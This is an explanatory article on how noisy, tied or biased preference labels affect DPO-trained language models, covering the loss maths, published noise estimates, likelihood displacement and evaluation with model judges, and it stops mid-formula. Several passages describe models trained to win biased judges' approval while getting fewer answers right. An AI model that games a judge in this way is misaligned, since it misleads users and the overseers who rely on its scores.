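# Effects of noisy or biased preference data on the capability of preference-optimised language models

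## What is preference optimisation, and what is wrong with its labels?

Preference optimisation trains a language model on comparisons between answers. A judge, who may be a person or another model, labels one of two answers to the same prompt as better, and training shifts the model towards answers like that one. Developers use the method to turn a program that continues text into an assistant that people find helpful. However, judges make mistakes, and some are systematic, such as favouring long or flattering answers. A model trained on these labels may give worse answers than its developers wanted. It may also become worse at mathematics, coding or recalling facts, though this is harder to establish.

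### From base model to DPO

A developer first trains a network to predict the next piece of text across a huge collection of documents. The resulting base model has a lot of knowledge and some ability to reason, but it may respond to a question with more questions, because documents often contain lists of them. The developer then trains the model to imitate example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) describe SFT as establishing the instruction-following that preference training builds on.

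Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that people's judgements of which answer is better are often easier to collect than example answers written by experts. The last stage of training therefore uses preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two answers, one labelled chosen and the other rejected.

To learn from such pairs, a training method needs some assumption about how a judge chooses. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every answer a hidden score, the reward, and ties the choice to the difference between the scores:

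$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, $r(x,y)$ is the reward of an answer, and the left-hand side is the probability that the judge prefers $y_1$. The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns any number into a probability. If the rewards are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred. If they differ by 2, the better answer has an 88% chance, and if they differ by 0.5, it has only a 62% chance. So even a dataset that fitted the formula perfectly would contain many labels that favour the worse answer, mostly for pairs with similar rewards.

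The older way to use the formula is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers fit a separate network, the reward model, to the labels. They then train the language model by trial and error to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model. Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO) gets rid of the separate network. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: the model that best trades reward against the penalty is the starting model with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that for the reward gives β times the logarithm of how much likelier the new model is than the old one to write the answer, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That extra term is very expensive to estimate. But Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the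 same prompt, so the term cancels. What remains is a loss, a number that training tries to make small:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

This is the loss for one pair, and training averages it over the dataset. The chosen answer is $y_c$ and the rejected answer is $y_r$. The term $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with adjustable weights θ, writes answer $y$ after prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. The positive number β (beta) sets how strongly training holds the model near the reference. The margin is everything inside the outer brackets, including β.

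A real pair makes this concrete. A user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. One answer suggests a large dog bed, a pillow or toys. The other suggests talking with the dog and letting it explain what it needs. Suppose that the label favours the dog bed, that β is 0.1, and that the log-probabilities of the two answers are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Answer | Reference model | Model in training | Gain |
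|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a dog bed | −30 | −27 | +3 |
| Talk with the dog | −28 | −33 | −5 |

The margin is 0.1 × (3 − (−5)) = 0.8. Since σ(0.8) is 0.69, the loss is −log 0.69, or 0.37. This is down from a loss of 0.69 at the start of training, when the model and the reference are identical and every pair has a margin of 0. With β at 0.5, the same shift would give a margin of 4 and a loss of 0.02. Moving further would then barely reduce the loss, which is how a larger β keeps the model close to the reference.

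In the dataset that contains this pair, the label is reversed, so the chosen answer is the one about talking with the dog. The margin is then −0.8 and the loss is 1.17. Training reduces the loss by making the silly answer more likely, because the formula is the same whether or not the label is correct.

### Who does the labelling

The dog pair comes from HH-RLHF (HH for "helpful and harmless"), a dataset that Anthropic built with crowd workers. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the workers saw two responses and chose the more helpful and honest one or, when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one. Anthropic assessed workers mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, and did not filter them by how often they agreed with other people's choices. OpenAI was more selective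 about labellers for its InstructGPT models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes a screening test and a team of about 40 contractors. Ordinary users also label responses on the website Chatbot Arena, where they put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports gathering around 30,000 such votes in a month.

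In many experiments the judge is a model. UltraFeedback (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), another widely used dataset, has no human labels. It contains 63,967 prompts from six public datasets, each answered by four models drawn at random from a pool of 17. OpenAI's GPT-4 was given all four answers together and scored each from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, with a written reason for each score. Comparing the scores yields about 340,000 pairs.

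Cui and colleagues also asked three students to judge 400 pairs, a quarter of them from UltraFeedback and the rest from test sets. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 59.7% of the time, counting ties, against 33% by chance. The students agreed with one another slightly less often. By this measure GPT-4 is as good a labeller as a person. But any bias in GPT-4's judgements affects the whole of UltraFeedback, whereas HH-RLHF mixes the biases of many workers.

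### Four faults

The simplest fault is a random flip, which happens when an annotator misclicks, stops paying attention or misreads the instructions. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also lists uneven expertise and deliberate sabotage as causes. For theoretical work, *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) defines a dataset in which every label has the same probability ε, the noise rate, of being flipped. A flip affects only the label, not the quality of the answers, so swapping the label back repairs the pair completely.

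Near-ties are a different problem. In one HH-RLHF pair, a user wants help with an outdoor running routine, and both answers merely ask what kind of running or program the user has in mind. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, scored this pair with ten reward models and found an average gap of 0.0027. Neither label would be a mistake here, but the label format has no option for "about equal", so the dataset records one answer as chosen, exactly as it would for a clear win. Im and Li model near-ties separately, with the probability of each label equal to σ(gap/ω). This is the Bradley–Terry model when ω = 1, and a larger ω moves the probability of every label closer to one half.

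*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) shows how much near-ties matter. Its researchers agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons of summaries and about 80% of the easiest. Agreement reached about 95% where they had discussed the comparisons. Some of that increase may have come from researchers persuading one another, but it suggests that much of the disagreement came from haste.

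Labels can also be consistently biased, when the judge rewards a feature other than quality, such as length, flattery or a confident tone. Random flips partly cancel out over many pairs, but a consistent bias favours the same feature every time, so a model can learn that feature as though it were quality. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers and then swapped their order. It gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases, and in the other cases it mostly favoured whichever answer came first. Shuffling the order turns this bias into random noise, but it can't remove a bias towards length, because length is a property of the answer itself.

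The last fault is in the answers themselves, so correct labels cannot fix it. Suppose a user who has been asking how to rob a neighbour's house asks whether to go late at night, and both answers go along with the plan. One may be less bad than the other, and the label may correctly pick it, but both are still poor answers. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) counts pairs with poor prompts or poor answers as low-quality preference data, along with pairs that have unreliable labels. DPO on a pair of poor answers raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse one. The damage could be greater if the developer also uses the chosen answers for SFT, since this trains the model to copy the poor answer directly. Using the chosen answers this way is common practice. Yeh and Li do it in their benchmark, and Rafailov and colleagues recommend it when no SFT model is available.

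In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) had three annotators relabel 160 HH-RLHF pairs, with "both are good" and "both are bad" as extra options. Most annotators judged both answers bad in about a quarter of the pairs and preferred the rejected answer in another quarter. The sample deliberately included many disputed pairs, so these shares do not apply to the whole dataset, but they do show that pairs with two bad answers are not rare compared with wrong labels.

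### How much noise is there?

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, collected noise rates from earlier work and put the usual range at 20 to 40 per cent. They define a noisy label as one that disagrees with a "gold" judge, whom they assume to be right. Real datasets come with no such judge. Every published rate therefore measures disagreement with some stand-in, and the stand-ins differ a good deal:

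| Labels under test | Stand-in for the truth | Disagreement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled labellers, MT-Bench | Each other | 19% without ties, 37% with ties | Zheng and colleagues |
| Reward models, several datasets | Human labels | 21–37% | Gao and colleagues |
| Human labels, HH-RLHF | Eight outside reward models | 25.8% | Yeh and colleagues |
| Human labels, HH-RLHF | Ten reward models trained on HH-RLHF | About 25% | Wang and colleagues |

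The first figure comes from 58 labellers, mostly graduate students, who judged answers to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions. Zheng and colleagues describe them as more skilled than average crowd workers, but Gao and colleagues attribute the figure to crowd workers, and others have repeated the range since. The 19% and the 37% come from counting the same sort of votes in two ways, one including ties and the other excluding them, so they are not a spread between good and bad labellers.

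The rate at which two people disagree is also different from the rate at which each of them errs. If each errs independently at a rate *e*, they disagree on 2*e*(1 − *e*) of the pairs, so 19% disagreement corresponds to an error rate of about 11% for each person. For HH-RLHF, Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers only about 63% of the time. The same calculation implies that the workers' error rate was about 25% if the researchers erred as often as they did, and higher if the researchers erred less. Both calculations count every difference of opinion as an error.

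The reward-model noise rates are measured against human labels, whereas the HH-RLHF estimates measure human labels against reward models. Two of the reward-model rates come from UltraRM, which Cui and colleagues trained. It matched the human label on 73.7% of pairs in a dataset of Reddit preferences and on 65.2% in one of web-based question answering, and Gao and colleagues count the remaining 26.3% and 34.8% as the model's noise. Because the two sets of rates use different standards, it makes little sense to average them or quote them as one range.

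The "over 25%" figure for HH-RLHF is often repeated, and Im and Li cite it as the share of noise in the dataset. It comes from Yeh and colleagues, who checked each human label against eight high-scoring public reward models. On 7.1% of the pairs, none of the reward models agreed with the human label, and on another 18.7% only one to three did. The combined share was 21% for the helpfulness pairs and 39% for the harmlessness pairs, where the annotators often found both answers bad. Such reward models are typically trained on datasets such as UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 labelled, so part of the disagreement may be between Anthropic's crowd workers and GPT-4.

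The estimate by Wang and colleagues avoids that problem because their ten reward models were trained on HH-RLHF itself. Even so, the models on average scored the rejected answer higher in about a quarter of the pairs. The researchers also had GPT-4 label a held-out set. It agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs where the reward models' scores most strongly supported that label, but on only 16.4% of the 500 where the scores most strongly contradicted it. Some labels are therefore clearly wrong, but a model trained on pooled labels learns the majority's taste and will also mark down sincere minority views.

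Yeh and colleagues offer the best evidence on how much of this is honest disagreement. Among the pairs where no reward model supported the original label and their own annotators also opposed it, they attributed 64% to mistakes, like the one about the dog. Where their three annotators disagreed, mistakes accounted for only 2%. The rest was mostly different thresholds for helpfulness or harm (37%), different criteria (29%) and differences in taste (28%), such as whether a visitor to San Diego would prefer shopping or the zoo. The contrast is large, though the samples were small and coded by hand.

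The wording of the task also affects how often annotators agree. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowd workers who gave one overall verdict on helpfulness and safety agreed 61.65% of the time. When they judged the two separately, agreement rose to 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. Asking for two judgements at once produces "noise" even from careful people. Cao and colleagues write that 20 to 40 per cent of pairs may be "corrupted or inconsistent", and many of these are probably inconsistent rather than corrupted.

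### Two outcomes to keep apart

Faulty labels could lower a model's preference quality or its task capability. Preference quality is how much a judge likes the model's answers. Researchers usually measure it by win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge prefers one model's answer to another's. Task capability is the model's score on tests with checkable answers, such as knowledge questions, mathematics and code.

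A model's ratings from a judge can change separately from its capability. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B, a small base model, on about 3,000 selected conversations. Its score on MT-Bench, which GPT-4 grades out of 10, rose from 2.74 to 5.95, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2% to 37.3%. A judge's approval is also weak evidence of correctness. On a set of mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, and in 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference solution. A model could therefore win more comparisons while making more mathematical errors, or write less polished answers without becoming less accurate.

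Much of the research on noisy labels measures only the first outcome. Gao and colleagues, who added artificial noise to preference data, report win rates, and Yeh and Li report win rates and reward-model scores. We cannot tell from a fall in either measure whether the model has become worse at arithmetic.

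## What does a wrong label do during training?

Each training step changes the model's weights slightly, in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The effect of a wrong label therefore depends on the slope of the DPO loss.

### How hard each pair pushes

Call the margin $m$, so that the loss for one pair is $-\log\sigma(m)$. Its slope with respect to the margin is

$$\frac{d}{dm}\big[-\log\sigma(m)\big] = -\big(1-\sigma(m)\big) = -\sigma(-m)$$

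The margin depends on the weights θ through the log-probabilities of the two answers. The reference model never changes, so its terms drop out, and a training step moves the weights in proportion to

$$-\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)\big]$$

The symbol $\nabla_\theta$ stands for the change in weights that raises a quantity fastest. The bracketed term pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down, and σ(−m) scales the size of that push. This factor is close to 1 when the model strongly disagrees with the label and close to 0 when it strongly agrees.

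Reversing a label swaps the two answers, which reverses the push and changes the sign of the margin. In the dog example, the model had moved towards the dog bed, with a margin of 0.8 under the correct label and −0.8 under the reversed one. The weight is 0.31 for the correct label and 0.69 for the reversed one, so the wrong label pushes more than twice as hard as the correct one would have.

This weighting is useful when labels are good, because it concentrates training on pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without it could make the model degenerate. But *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) points out that DPO's strongest updates fall where badly labelled pairs are likely to lie, so the weighting does harm when labels are bad. Once a model has learned to rank answers well, a pair with a flipped label looks the same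 as a serious mistake by the model. Some later losses, such as the one in *FocalPO* (2025), give less weight to pairs that the model appears to rank wrongly.

### From the first step to the balance point

Every margin is 0 before the first step, so every pair has a weight of ½, as *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* (2026) notes in its own derivation. Let $g$ be the average push that the pairs would give with correct labels and full weight. If a random share ε of the labels point the wrong way, the average push becomes

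$$(1-\varepsilon)\tfrac{1}{2}g - \varepsilon\tfrac{1}{2}g = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-2\varepsilon)\,g$$

Flipped labels therefore multiply the average push by 1−2ε, where ε is the noise rate, without changing its direction. At a noise rate of 20% the push is 60% as strong as with clean labels, and at 50% it vanishes.

The weights change as the model learns. Suppose it has learned to favour the better answer by a margin of 2. A correctly labelled pair then has a weight of σ(−2), or 0.12, while a flipped pair has a margin of −2 and a weight of σ(2), or 0.88. With 20% of labels flipped, the correct labels contribute 0.8 × 0.12 = 0.10 and the flipped ones 0.2 × 0.88 = 0.18. The flipped labels have more total weight, so the margin shrinks.

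The two sides balance when

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(-m) = \varepsilon\,\sigma(m) \quad\Longrightarrow\quad m = \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

because σ(m)/σ(−m) equals $e^m$. At 20% noise the balance point is ln 4, or about 1.39. The loss there averages 0.50, compared with 0.69 at the start of training.

| Noise rate ε | Average push at the start | Margin at balance | Average loss at balance |
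|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | No limit | Approaches 0 |
| 0.1 | 80% | 2.20 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 60% | 1.39 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 40% | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| 0.4 | 20% | 0.41 | 0.67 |

A model at the balance point still prefers the better answer. Since σ(1.39) is 0.8, it predicts with 80% confidence that the label will favour that answer, which matches how often the label is right. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the more general rule that a training step raises an answer's likelihood when the answer wins more often than the model predicts. The preference is also strong, because with β at 0.1, a margin of 1.39 means that training has multiplied the odds of the better answer against the worse one by about a million.

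All this assumes that correct and flipped pairs share one margin, as they do when the model learns a general rule such as suggesting things that a dog can use. But a large network can also memorise individual pairs. It can fit a flipped pair by making the bad answer more likely for that prompt alone, leaving the general rule mostly intact. As the flipped pair's margin rises, its weight falls, so it stops holding back the correct pairs, and their margins grow past 1.39. Most datasets make this easy because they contain each pair only once, so no second label contradicts the first.

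Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, derived the same balance point and tested it on Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters. They measure the margin without the factor β, so their formula predicts margins of 29, 22 and 14 at noise rates of 5, 10 and 20 per cent. The measured margins were 114, 97 and 64. They fell as noise rose, as predicted, but were about four times the predicted values. Xu and colleagues correct for the gap with a factor fitted to the clean run, and attribute it to the way pairs that share weights affect one another. Memorisation would also raise the margins, and the experiment does not separate the two causes. In another test, which built the balance into the loss, margins were 25 to 35 times the formula's value, so a developer could not use the formula to infer a noise rate from a measured margin.

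The clean run reached a margin of 1,041, about nine times the margin at 5% noise. With perfectly consistent labels, the margin keeps growing without limit, roughly with the logarithm of training time. Xu and colleagues therefore describe noise as a form of implicit regularisation, meaning that it unintentionally limits how far training moves the model. In principle, a model that moves less is also less likely to lose other abilities, so random flips need not damage capability at all.

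### When both answers lose probability

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' changes in log-probability, so training can reduce it while making both answers less likely. For example, with the dog pair's label corrected, the log-probability of the dog bed might fall from −30 to −33, and that of talking with the dog from −28 to −41. The margin is then 0.1 × (−3 + 13) = 1.0 and the loss is 0.31. This is lower than the 0.37 in the earlier example, where the dog bed became likelier, even though the dog bed is now 20 times less likely than before training.

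*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement. Probabilities sum to one, so any probability the two answers lose goes to other text. The displacement is benign if that text is about as good as the chosen answer, and catastrophic if it is much worse.

In their simplest experiment, they trained a model on one prompt at a time. The prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and each answer was a single token (a word or part of a word). When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to other spellings of "yes". These figures are averages over ten prompts. Base models without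 SFT behaved similarly.

A language model's last layer holds a vector for each token, and the model scores a token by how well its vector matches the model's internal summary of the text so far. A DPO step moves that summary in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. When the two tokens are similar, such as "No" and "Never", the subtraction removes most of their shared meaning, and what remains can point towards a word that means the opposite of both.

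For longer answers, Razin and colleagues used the model's internal representations to score how similar the two answers in a pair were. They trained models on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs, each set with a different level of similarity. The probability of the chosen answers fell further when the pairs were more similar, and rose in the least similar sets. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict the effect.

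This makes near-ties risky even when their labels are right. In another experiment, Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. The model's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. The labels for similar answers came from a reward model, but random labels gave much the same results, so the damage came from contrasting two similar answers, whichever one was labelled "chosen".

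Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, describe a related mechanism, the squeezing effect. Suppose that a model gives four possible next tokens probabilities of 90%, 6%, 3% and 1%, and that one training step pushes down the last. The slope of the log-probability spreads the compensating push in proportion to current probability, so nearly all of it goes to the favourite. A step of size 1 on the token scores gives:

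| Token | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Favourite | 90% | 95.7% |
| Second | 6% | 2.8% |
| Third | 3% | 1.3% |
| Pushed down | 1% | 0.2% |

The second and third tokens lose more than half their probability even though the step did not target them. If the chosen answer depends on one of these tokens, that answer also becomes less likely. The effect is strongest when the rejected answer was already unlikely, which is common in datasets of answers written by people or by other models. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports that the effect intensifies during training as the rejected answers become less likely.

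Later work has found displacement in ordinary training runs. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) tracked ten chosen summaries, sampled at random, while Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on them for four passes through the data, and all ten became steadily less likely. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports the same pattern on held-out pairs, which the model did not train on. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* attributes the squeezing effect to directions in which the loss curves steeply, where training against rejected answers makes errors grow quickly.

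This could harm performance in mathematics or coding because an arithmetic problem has only one right answer, so probability that leaves it is likely to go to a wrong one. A question about dog presents has many good answers, so probability that leaves one may well go to another. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) makes this argument and cites four earlier papers in which DPO tended to degrade mathematics and reasoning. *Surgical Post-Training* (2026) also considers DPO unsuitable for reasoning. Late in its training runs, the chosen answers stopped gaining while the rejected ones fell sharply.

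Pairs of worked solutions are also often very similar. *ChainPrune* (2026) gives an example in which both solutions to an equation rewrite the powers, compare the exponents and solve the same quadratic, so lowering the probability of the rejected solution also lowers the probability of correct algebra.

Some evidence suggests that displacement causes capability loss, but it is incomplete. In *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026), a variant of DPO designed to limit displacement preserved benchmark scores better than DPO did, and on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct it raised them by over 3% on average. But the variant may have helped in other ways. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has often improved benchmark results, and infer that displacement is often benign in general use. Capability loss must also have other causes, because *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports it in models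 trained with an additional SFT term, which kept the likelihood of the chosen answers almost constant.

Displacement can thus happen without wrong labels, but they can make it worse. Razin and colleagues' theory predicts that a chosen answer's probability falls further when the same answer appears as the rejected one elsewhere in the data. Random flips create such contradictions whenever similar answers recur. A flipped label also directly lowers the better answer's probability, with a weight that grows as the model improves.

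### How many pairs does it take to outvote the noise?

Flipped labels weaken the average push at the start of training, but they do not reduce the random variation between pairs. With $N$ pairs, this variation adds an error of roughly $1/\sqrt{N}$ to an average whose useful part is proportional to $1-2\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of labels flipped. Keeping the same ratio of useful part to error as with clean labels takes $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many pairs, which is 2.8 times as many at 20% noise, 6.3 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%.

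Im and Li prove a result of this form for DPO and several related losses, in a much simplified setting. Each prompt is a vector of length one, and the right answer is one of two tokens. The prompts form two clusters, one for each answer, each following a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is like a bell curve on the surface of a sphere. The number γ measures how tightly the clusters bunch around their centres, and 2φ is the angle between the centres. Labels flip independently with probability ε. The proof covers only a limited number of training steps, during which the loss stays within a constant factor of its starting value, so it leaves out the later stage in which a model memorises individual pairs.

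Under these conditions the model almost always ranks new pairs correctly, provided that

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{1}{2} - C\,\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}$$

Here $C$ depends on how far apart the clusters are and how long training lasts. With enough data, the tolerable noise rate approaches one half. For loosely bunched clusters, the number of pairs needed grows at least as fast as $1/(\gamma^2(1-2\varepsilon)^2)$, ignoring logarithms, so halving $\gamma$ quadruples this lower bound.

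Im and Li also show that accuracy declines almost in a straight line as the noise rate ε approaches one half. Flipping every label in a dataset produces a model with exactly the opposite rankings, so the errors at ε and 1−ε add up to one. The error must therefore be one half at ε = 0.5, and its curve has no bend at that point, which is why the decline is nearly straight there. If the clusters are well separated, accuracy stays high over a wide range of noise rates and then drops steeply.

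Taken literally, the formal guarantee covers no realistic dataset. It requires cos φ to be below 1/5 and tan φ to be at most $\sqrt{\log N}$, which together imply more than $e^{24}$ pairs, or about 26 billion. UltraFeedback yields about 340,000. The conditions also require the cluster centres to be at least 156 degrees apart, whereas Im and Li's measurements on Llama-3.1-8B suggest an angle of about 8 degrees for their better-separated dataset, if the reported lengths and distances share a scale. The theorem is more useful for identifying which factors matter than for setting safe noise rates.

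In experiments closer to practice, Im and Li fine-tuned all the weights of Llama models on statements that express a particular attitude, which the model had to accept or reject. They raised the noise rate from 0 to 50% in steps of five points and averaged ten runs at each level. One dataset concerned a desire to remove safety precautions, and the other a willingness to make "acausal trades" (bargains between parties who cannot communicate). The two kinds of statement were close together in the model's representations for the first dataset and further apart for the second. Accuracy withstood higher noise rates on the second dataset, as the theory predicts.

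The models differed too:

| Model | Separation, safety precautions | Separation, acausal trades | Robustness to flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.3 | 10.3 | Lowest |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 18.3 | Middle |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 7.2 | 19.5 | Highest |

This suggests that small base models are more vulnerable to noise, because they represent good and bad answers less distinctly. But three models from one family, tested on answers of at most six tokens, are weak evidence for a general rule.

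Both the theorem and the experiments concern how accurately a model tells answers apart. Im and Li define an error as a new pair on which the margin is zero or negative. A model could make no such errors even if displacement lowered the probability of both answers in every pair. Their results put no bound on how many mathematics problems or coding tasks the model gets wrong.

### Signs of noise in training curves

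Developers usually plot the loss, the margins and the accuracy during training, and read samples of the model's output. Random flips should leave traces in all of these, but so do other problems:

| What to look at | Likely effect of random flips | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Levels off well above zero, or keeps falling as the model memorises | Near-ties, too low a learning rate |
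| Margins | Smaller on average, with some pairs strongly negative early on | Difficult pairs with correct labels |
| Training and held-out accuracy | A widening gap as the model memorises wrong labels | Ordinary overfitting |
| Sampled text | Repeated phrases, if training pushes too hard against unlikely answers | The squeezing effect with correct labels |

Most of these expectations follow from the arithmetic above. There is also direct evidence for the one about margins, which Xu and colleagues measured at four noise rates. The link to repetition is more tentative. Ren and Sutherland suggest that squeezing might cause repetition, but squeezing does not require wrong labels.

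Held-out accuracy is easy to misread, because the held-out labels usually contain the same noise. If 20% of them are wrong, a model that ranks every pair correctly scores only 80%. One that ranks 90% correctly scores 74%, since it gets credit for some of its mistakes and loses credit for some correct rankings. A low score may reflect errors in the test labels more than errors by the model. Carefully relabelling a few hundred held-out pairs would help to distinguish them.

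A low margin may not mean that a pair is mislabelled. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) compared HH-RLHF pairs with extreme margins and concluded that the margin may not be a valid measure of data quality. Even a positive margin is weak evidence of what the model will write, because it only measures improvement over the reference model. In the dog example, the reference model favours talking with the dog by 2 units of log-probability. If training raised the log-probability of the dog bed answer by 0.5 and lowered that of the other answer by 0.5, the margin would be positive, but the model would still favour talking with the dog. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* calls this "premature satisfaction", because the pair's weight starts to fall before the model ranks the answers correctly.

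Consistent bias may produce no warning signs. If the judge always favours longer answers, the loss falls, the margins grow, and held-out accuracy is high because the held-out labels favour longer answers too. By these measures, a strongly biased dataset can look cleaner than an unbiased one with many close calls.

The curves don't measure task capability either. On AIME, a competition mathematics exam, Xu and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.13 between the margin and accuracy.

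## How is a loss of task capability measured?

To find out whether training has made a model worse at its tasks, researchers compare its test results with those of the SFT model it started from. However, some of the usual tests only measure how well the model matches the preferences behind the labels.

### Agreement with held-out labels

Held-out preference accuracy is the share of unseen preference pairs on which the model's margin is positive. It takes little compute because the model only has to score existing answers. This also means it cannot detect a loss of capability, since a model may rank two worked solutions correctly but be unable to write either.

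It is also a poor guide for choosing settings. Najafi and Fyshe (2025), in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, used it to tune models of 135 million to 8 billion parameters. The smallest β they tested, 0.01, which sets the loosest constraint, scored best every time. They therefore trained with three values of β and plotted each model's win rate against its average accuracy on ten benchmarks.

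A larger margin is also an unreliable sign of progress. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.91 between the margin and the score on a set of logic probes across 13 measurements of Llama-2-7B, so models that fitted their labels more closely tended to score lower on logic.

### Win rates

A win rate compares written answers, so it is closer to what users experience. It depends on the prompts, the opponent and the judge. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts and uses answers from GPT-4 Turbo as the opponent, while Arena-Hard has 500 harder prompts. The judge is usually a large language model, but a reward model can also do the job, with the higher-scoring answer counted as the winner. (The "mean win rate" in some papers is something else, a ranking across benchmarks, which the section on small base models recalculates.)

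Judges can notice factual errors but may give them little weight. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) altered one model's answers and measured how far its Arena-Hard score fell, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Changing one important fact in each answer cut the score by 13%, while condensing the answers cut it by 63% and making them sarcastic cut it by 96%. Across eight leading models, Arena-Hard scores correlated at 0.81 with votes on Chatbot Arena but only 0.40 with HELM, a suite of tests with known answers.

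Because judges tend to like long answers, AlpacaEval 2 also reports a length-controlled win rate. It fits a statistical model that predicts the judge's choice partly from the difference in length, then estimates what the win rate would be if that difference were zero. This correction can change whether a training method appears to help or hurt. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, cut both answers in each training pair to the length of the shorter one. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this made the model's answers about a fifth shorter and lowered the raw win rate from 63.3% to 58.2%, but raised the length-controlled win rate from 65.9% to 70.4%.

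Controlling win rates for length does not correct for flattery, a confident tone or wrong answers. In *LSC-DPO*, Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B with DPO and with R-DPO, a variant that penalises length. The length-controlled win rates were almost the same, at 19.2% and 19.5%. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the SFT model scored 49.2%, the DPO model 55.0% and the R-DPO model 39.6%. The gap of about 15 points between DPO and R-DPO does not show up in the win rates. On Qwen3-8B the two methods scored within 0.3 points of each other on GSM8K, so R-DPO does not always cause this loss.

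### When the judge shares the labels' bias

Suppose that the labels favour long, confident answers and that the judge does too. Training then moves the model towards whatever the judge rewards. In this invented example, the judge marks each answer as correct or incorrect:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are correct | 60% | 50% |
| Correct answers that the judge accepts | 90% | 95% |
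| Wrong answers that the judge accepts | 30% | 60% |
| Score from the judge | 66% | 77.5% |

The model has become 10 points worse, but its score has risen by 11.5 points because the judge is now twice as likely to accept its wrong answers.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend correcting the raw score with a sample of answers that people have also graded. The sample gives the judge's sensitivity $q_1$, the share of correct answers it accepts, and its specificity $q_0$, the share of wrong answers it rejects. If the raw score is $\hat p$, the corrected score is

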